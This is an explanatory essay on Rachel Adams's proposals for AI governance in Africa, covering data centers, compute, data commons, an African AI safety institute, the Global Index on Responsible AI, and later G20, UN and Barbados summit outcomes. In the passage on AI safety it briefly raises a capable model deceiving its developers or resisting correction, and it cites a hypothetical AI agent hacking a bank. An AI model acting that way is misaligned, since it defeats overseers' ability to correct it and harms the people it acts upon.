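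*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more serious problem for the idea of empire, which is that highly capable AI might not need people's labour as colonialism did. In that case, the main danger for the Global South would be that the world economy no longer needs its workers, markets or political cooperation. Local elites with money and foreign connections would stay part of the system, while the poorest would drop out of it. If this forecast came true, Adams's comparison would no longer fit labour, though it might still fit minerals.

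### More data centers in Africa

Adams criticises data centers for the water and electricity they use, yet she wants more of them in Africa, which has few. She and Rosén argue that countries that build later can build better. They want smaller data centers in more places, run on renewable power and cooled where possible by natural means such as cold desert air at night. They point to geothermal power for digital infrastructure in Kenya and Ethiopia, and to wind and solar projects in South Africa. Many of these smaller centers would run small models such as InkubaLM, which Lelapa AI in Johannesburg trained on African languages.

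Renewable power is not enough by itself. If a data center buys electricity from an existing geothermal plant, less is left for homes and factories in a region where blackouts are already common, so the owner would need to pay for new supply. Cooling with air instead of water saves water but often takes more electricity.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot offer four useful tests of whether AI development is fair: who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a say in setting standards, and whether it builds local capacity. A large foreign-owned data center outside Nairobi that sold all its computing abroad would probably fail most of these, even if it ran on geothermal power, because Kenya would provide the land, electricity and water in return for some tax and a few permanent jobs. A smaller one would do much better if it paid for its own new power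 supply, trained local engineers and reserved some capacity for African universities and companies at an affordable price.

The smaller one would also cost more for each unit of computing, because large data centers are cheaper to run. Governments, donors or richer customers would have to cover the difference. Adams's idea of AI infrastructure as a global commons, from the UN Geneva interview, is one way to justify that spending. People who live nearby would still need a real chance to refuse. Opponents have already begun to organise. IDEMS's *Earthkeepers versus AI Empires (Part 1)* describes a meeting in Zambia where activists, researchers and civil society groups discussed concerns about large data centers.

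## What does she ask governments and international bodies to do?

In *AI in Africa*, an essay published in The Conversation on 25 September 2025, Adams asks governments to act on compute, data governance, skills, safety, and AI for local languages. She wrote it just before the G20's digital ministers met in Cape Town. Most of her requests are to African governments, but several would need money or cooperation from elsewhere.

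The essay is much more hopeful than the one from December 2024, which was mostly a forecast. This one is mostly a list of things to do, and she calls its five priorities "not defensive measures but a blueprint for empowerment". She still expects AI to magnify global divides "without deliberate action".

### The five priorities

Adams's first priority is computing power. Only 32 countries host specialised AI data centers, and the United States and China account for more than 90% of them. Africa has under 1% of the world's data center capacity, and only about 5% of its AI specialists have the resources they need for advanced work. Adams wants African governments to seek funding for regional data centers, share them across borders, and insist that foreign providers disclose who controls access. She cites Europe, which pooled over $8 billion in a joint high-performance computing programme. The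 programme is a good model for sharing machines that no single country could afford, but Adams does not say who would pay for an African version.

She wants stronger national data protection laws and regional data commons, which are shared stores that a community governs under agreed rules. For example, several countries could collect crop records in the same format and let local start-ups train models on them. Adams's own example is the Lacuna Fund, which has helped African researchers build more than 75 open datasets on subjects such as farming, health and little-recorded languages. Open datasets help fill gaps in neglected subjects, but they don't necessarily prevent the unpaid data extraction she objects to, because large foreign companies can usually download them too. The community governing a commons could set different terms for those companies, which makes the commons the more important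 part of her proposal.

Adams wants dedicated funding for datasets, tests and models in African languages, and for speech tools that help people who cannot read well. She describes Zuzi, a chatbot from the Cape Town non-profit Gender Rights in Tech. Survivors of gender-based violence can use it anonymously, in several South African languages, to learn about their rights and the legal and health services open to them. Zuzi illustrates why language matters, since a survivor may not want to explain herself in English, or to a person at all. Adams gives no figures on how many people use it or how well it works.

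To build skills, she asks for AI in school and university courses, more vocational training, and public campaigns aimed especially at women, rural communities and speakers of African languages. She gives no example here, but her own Global Center on AI Governance says it planned a free online course for 200 people and accepted more than 1,000.

Adams calls for an African AI safety institute and mandatory audits of high-risk systems. For example, if a government wanted to use software to decide who receives a welfare payment, an audit would check beforehand whether it wrongly rejects people such as informal workers without payslips. She also wants African countries to take part in the bodies that set technical standards, rather than simply receive rules written elsewhere.

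### What she means by AI safety

Adams had set out the case for the institute a month earlier, as one of 25 authors of a white paper. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, use "AI safety" to cover threats to people and the environment from almost any cause. They sort the risks into three groups, which they take from the International AI Safety Report 2025:

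- Malicious use includes election disinformation, police surveillance, and scams in which criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate a victim's relatives.
- Malfunction includes unreliable medical tools and biased software. In one well-known test, facial recognition programs made errors on 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women.
- Systemic risks include lost jobs, carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste.

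Someone who worries mainly about loss of control would first ask whether a very capable model could deceive its developers or resist correction, and whether this could end in human extinction. Segun and colleagues include existential risk in their definition of the field but do not examine it. "Loss of control" appears in one heading, above a discussion of autonomous drones, private military contractors, and militants who might capture AI-enabled weapons or use open models for propaganda. Under malfunction, they discuss only reliability and bias.

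They emphasize this because they fear that if powerful countries concentrate on technical questions, global rules will neglect the social and economic harms to which Africa is more exposed. That fear is reasonable, but loss of control could also hurt poorer countries. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that an AI lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A bank in Accra faces the same danger, and Ghana has even less influence than the United States over how the lab trains its models.

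The white paper proposes five measures: 

1. Governments should base AI policy on human rights and involve the people it affects.
2. An African AI Safety Institute should test locally developed models and study risks in the region.
3. Schools, universities and civil society groups should teach the public about AI.
4. A warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests of its accuracy in at least 25 African languages.
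5. The African Union should hold a yearly forum on AI safety for at least ten years.

The institute would also try to evaluate the most advanced foreign models. That would require a lot of computing power, so Adams's fifth priority partly depends on her first. The idea for the forum is partly an existing one, since the African Union's AI strategy, which Adams helped draft, already called for an annual conference. But Segun and colleagues would also have the forum negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states, which could matter much more than the discussions.

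When they wrote, Africa had no dedicated center for AI safety research and policy, and Kenya was the only African country in the international network of safety institutes. The closest equivalent since then is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which Adams co-leads with Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town, another of the paper's authors. One of its main projects works with community organizations to record how AI harms women and girls. The hub does research and training but is still far from being a continental institute that could test every important model. Because of the hub, Adams's center also has a direct interest in whether funders accept her argument.

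In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) reviewed speeches, press releases and national strategies and concluded that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety.

### How the Global Index supports her case

Adams claims that governments protect people from AI very unevenly. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores each country out of 100, gives her evidence beyond individual examples.

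For the second edition, the center hired a local expert in each country to collect the evidence, and reviewers checked it. On children's rights, for example, the expert in Ghana would look for a law or policy that deals with AI and children, record whether it is binding, and then look for signs that someone is carrying it out, such as a budget or an oversight body. Of the 135 countries, 55 had some framework on children's rights, but only 27 of those showed any sign of putting it into practice. The index also covers the work of civil society groups and the wider conditions for good governance.

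| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Released | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| Countries | 138 | 135 |
| African countries | 41 | 39 |
| Evidence from | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
| Main themes | Human rights, governance, capacities | Public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, trust and safety |

The first edition of the index, Global Center on AI Governance's *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024), found that protection of human rights lagged far behind the development of AI, and that gender equality was a critical gap. The first of its ten conclusions is that "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI", meaning that a country can have an AI strategy without protecting anyone. Scores were low almost everywhere. Georgia came 60th with a score of 17.83, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible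 AI and Georgia's Results* (2024), so more than half the countries scored no higher. Of the 41 African countries covered, 30 showed no evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

The Global Center on AI Governance reported the results of the second edition in its launch press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The average score was about 35. Countries in the Global North averaged 55, those in the Global South 27 and those in Africa 22. Norway came first with 74.66.

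Governments in the Global South have expanded their frameworks, though, from an average of 2.5 of the index's topics in the first edition to 4.7. The center points out that this is an increase of 88%, against 35% in the Global North. But countries there started higher and went from 8.2 topics to 11.1, so the gap grew from 5.7 topics to 6.4. And 78% of the frameworks in the Global South are not binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

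Some results bear directly on Adams's five priorities. Governments do fairly well on skills, with frameworks for retraining workers in 72 countries, but only 39 have frameworks that protect workers' rights. Governments in 52 countries support local-language technology, but few require developers to provide it. Only 18% of countries require the government to disclose the algorithms it uses. Without disclosure, people outside a ministry may not know that a system exists, which makes it hard for them to demand an audit.

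At the 2026 launch, Adams described a gap between "responsible AI as a commitment and responsible AI as a capability". She asked governments for enforceable obligations, independent oversight, public disclosure, monitoring, and ways for people to seek redress. Her remarks at the 2024 launch do not seem to have been widely reported.

In its annual report, the center promised more than 100,000 data points for the second edition, but the press release gives more than 68,000. The center may have discarded some during checking or counted them differently. The lower number does not affect the main findings.

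### What the index cannot show

An index of laws and programmes is weak evidence about people's lives. Kenya scored 39.53, above the world average and third in Africa. But the center also documented a case of unacceptable-risk AI there, and the Kenyan data labellers who work without permanent contracts gain nothing from the ranking. Conversely, a country with no AI policy may protect people reasonably well through ordinary courts and privacy law.

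The index does record some harm. Its researchers found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries. But misuse is easier to document where journalists and activists can work freely, so a country with no recorded cases may just be more secretive. Similarly, finding no evidence of safety work doesn't prove that there is none.

The index also doesn't measure the AI divide. Brazil scored 63.3, the United States 53.34, Nigeria 45.93 and China 43.58, but Nigeria is not ahead of China in AI. A country could rise in the rankings every year while falling further behind in income, computing power and ownership, and Adams's economic warnings would still come true.

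*Responsible AI. 2024* (2024) includes a frank tribute to the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI from someone who had once built an index and who compared all such methods to a "famous sausage factory". The Global Index is probably most useful as a checklist. A campaigner in Accra, for example, can use it to show that her government has not done something it promised. According to EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, the first edition informed policy in Kenya and Colombia, but EWMI is a partner in the project.

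### What followed in the G20 and India

Adams hoped the Cape Town meeting could be "a turning point". The ministers met on 29 September 2025, and Japan's Digital Agency notes that the outcome was a Chair's Statement. Such a statement summarises the discussion and commits nobody to spend money. The next day, the chair of the G20's AI task force issued another. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) uses language close to Adams's, calling for AI governance that allows "the meaningful participation of developing countries".

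The conference that followed produced the AI for Africa Initiative, which she had described as a practical way to carry out the African Union's strategy. G20 leaders welcomed it in November. WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund* reports that they described it in their declaration as a voluntary platform to expand access to compute and training. The $100 million fund in the title was separate and not yet open to applicants. Even the full $100 million would be about an eightieth of what Europe pooled for computing.

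South Africa then handed the G20 presidency to the United States. Research ICT Africa's *RIA hosts United Nations Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) had already asked how countries in the Global South could keep their partnerships going after the handover.

Adams questioned the pace of AI development at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where her center and 14 other organizations started the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its members plan to study harms together and share what they learn across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Meanwhile, officials from seven African and Asian countries held a closed meeting on AI infrastructure and safety through a network that has the center as its secretariat. These results are modest, but they don't depend on agreement from the US or Chinese government.

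### What followed at the UN

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Adams had discussed in her UN Geneva interview, was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 2,200 people from over 100 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. Their participation is progress on her demand for a voice.

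It is less clear what they gained by speaking. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence", including that unequal access to computing power, data and skills determines which countries can benefit from AI. This is almost the same as Adams's diagnosis. The co-chairs call sustained investment essential, but the document is a summary of a discussion and is not binding on anyone. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

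Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at the end of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged countries to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and support for countries that cannot manage these alone. He has also proposed a global fund to build AI capacity. Summit participants suggested that governments, companies and philanthropies give every country basic computing power through shared regional pools of chips.

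The regional pools closely match what Adams asked for in 2025, but many others wanted the same thing, so this doesn't show that she influenced the proposal. The framework also combines her concerns with those of people who fear loss of control. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and that the companies that build them must be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to meet his deadline.

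### Cost, enforcement and rivalry

The most obvious objection to Adams's programme is its cost. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) calls for financing and measurable progress to back up countries' commitments. Adams proposes sharing the expense, first among African countries and then, by treating AI infrastructure as a global commons, with the rest of the world. Sharing would let more people use the same expensive chips. But a finance minister in Malawi would still have to choose between paying into a regional data center and connecting rural schools to the grid, and Adams does not explain how to rank her five priorities when there isn't enough money for all of them.

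She is more candid about enforcement, writing in September 2025 that African governments had limited capacity for it. Later figures from her own index show that only 21% of Africa's documented frameworks are legally enforceable. Frameworks on ethics and sustainability are the most widespread, but governments have put just a fifth of them into practice. Mandatory audits could likewise become a rule that nobody applies. It might be better to start with a few systems that can do serious damage, such as software for welfare or policing, and train enough auditors to check those properly.

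Rivalry between the great powers is harder for her to answer. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker argues that competing American, Chinese and UN models leave the Global Majority with less and less choice. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that technology executives whom President Trump convened in September signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, far from the independent oversight Guterres wants. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that fast progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis.

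Adams and her co-authors, like Schoemaker, favour regional collaboration. They note that Africa often gets its AI through American and Chinese companies. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centers, for example, and Microsoft and its partner G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. A single government can easily feel it has to accept the company's terms. If all 55 members of the African Union negotiated together, they could ask for more. Mottley wants the power to switch off a foreign model in an emergency, and says this "has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados would struggle to insist on that alone, but a company might hesitate to lose a whole continent's business.
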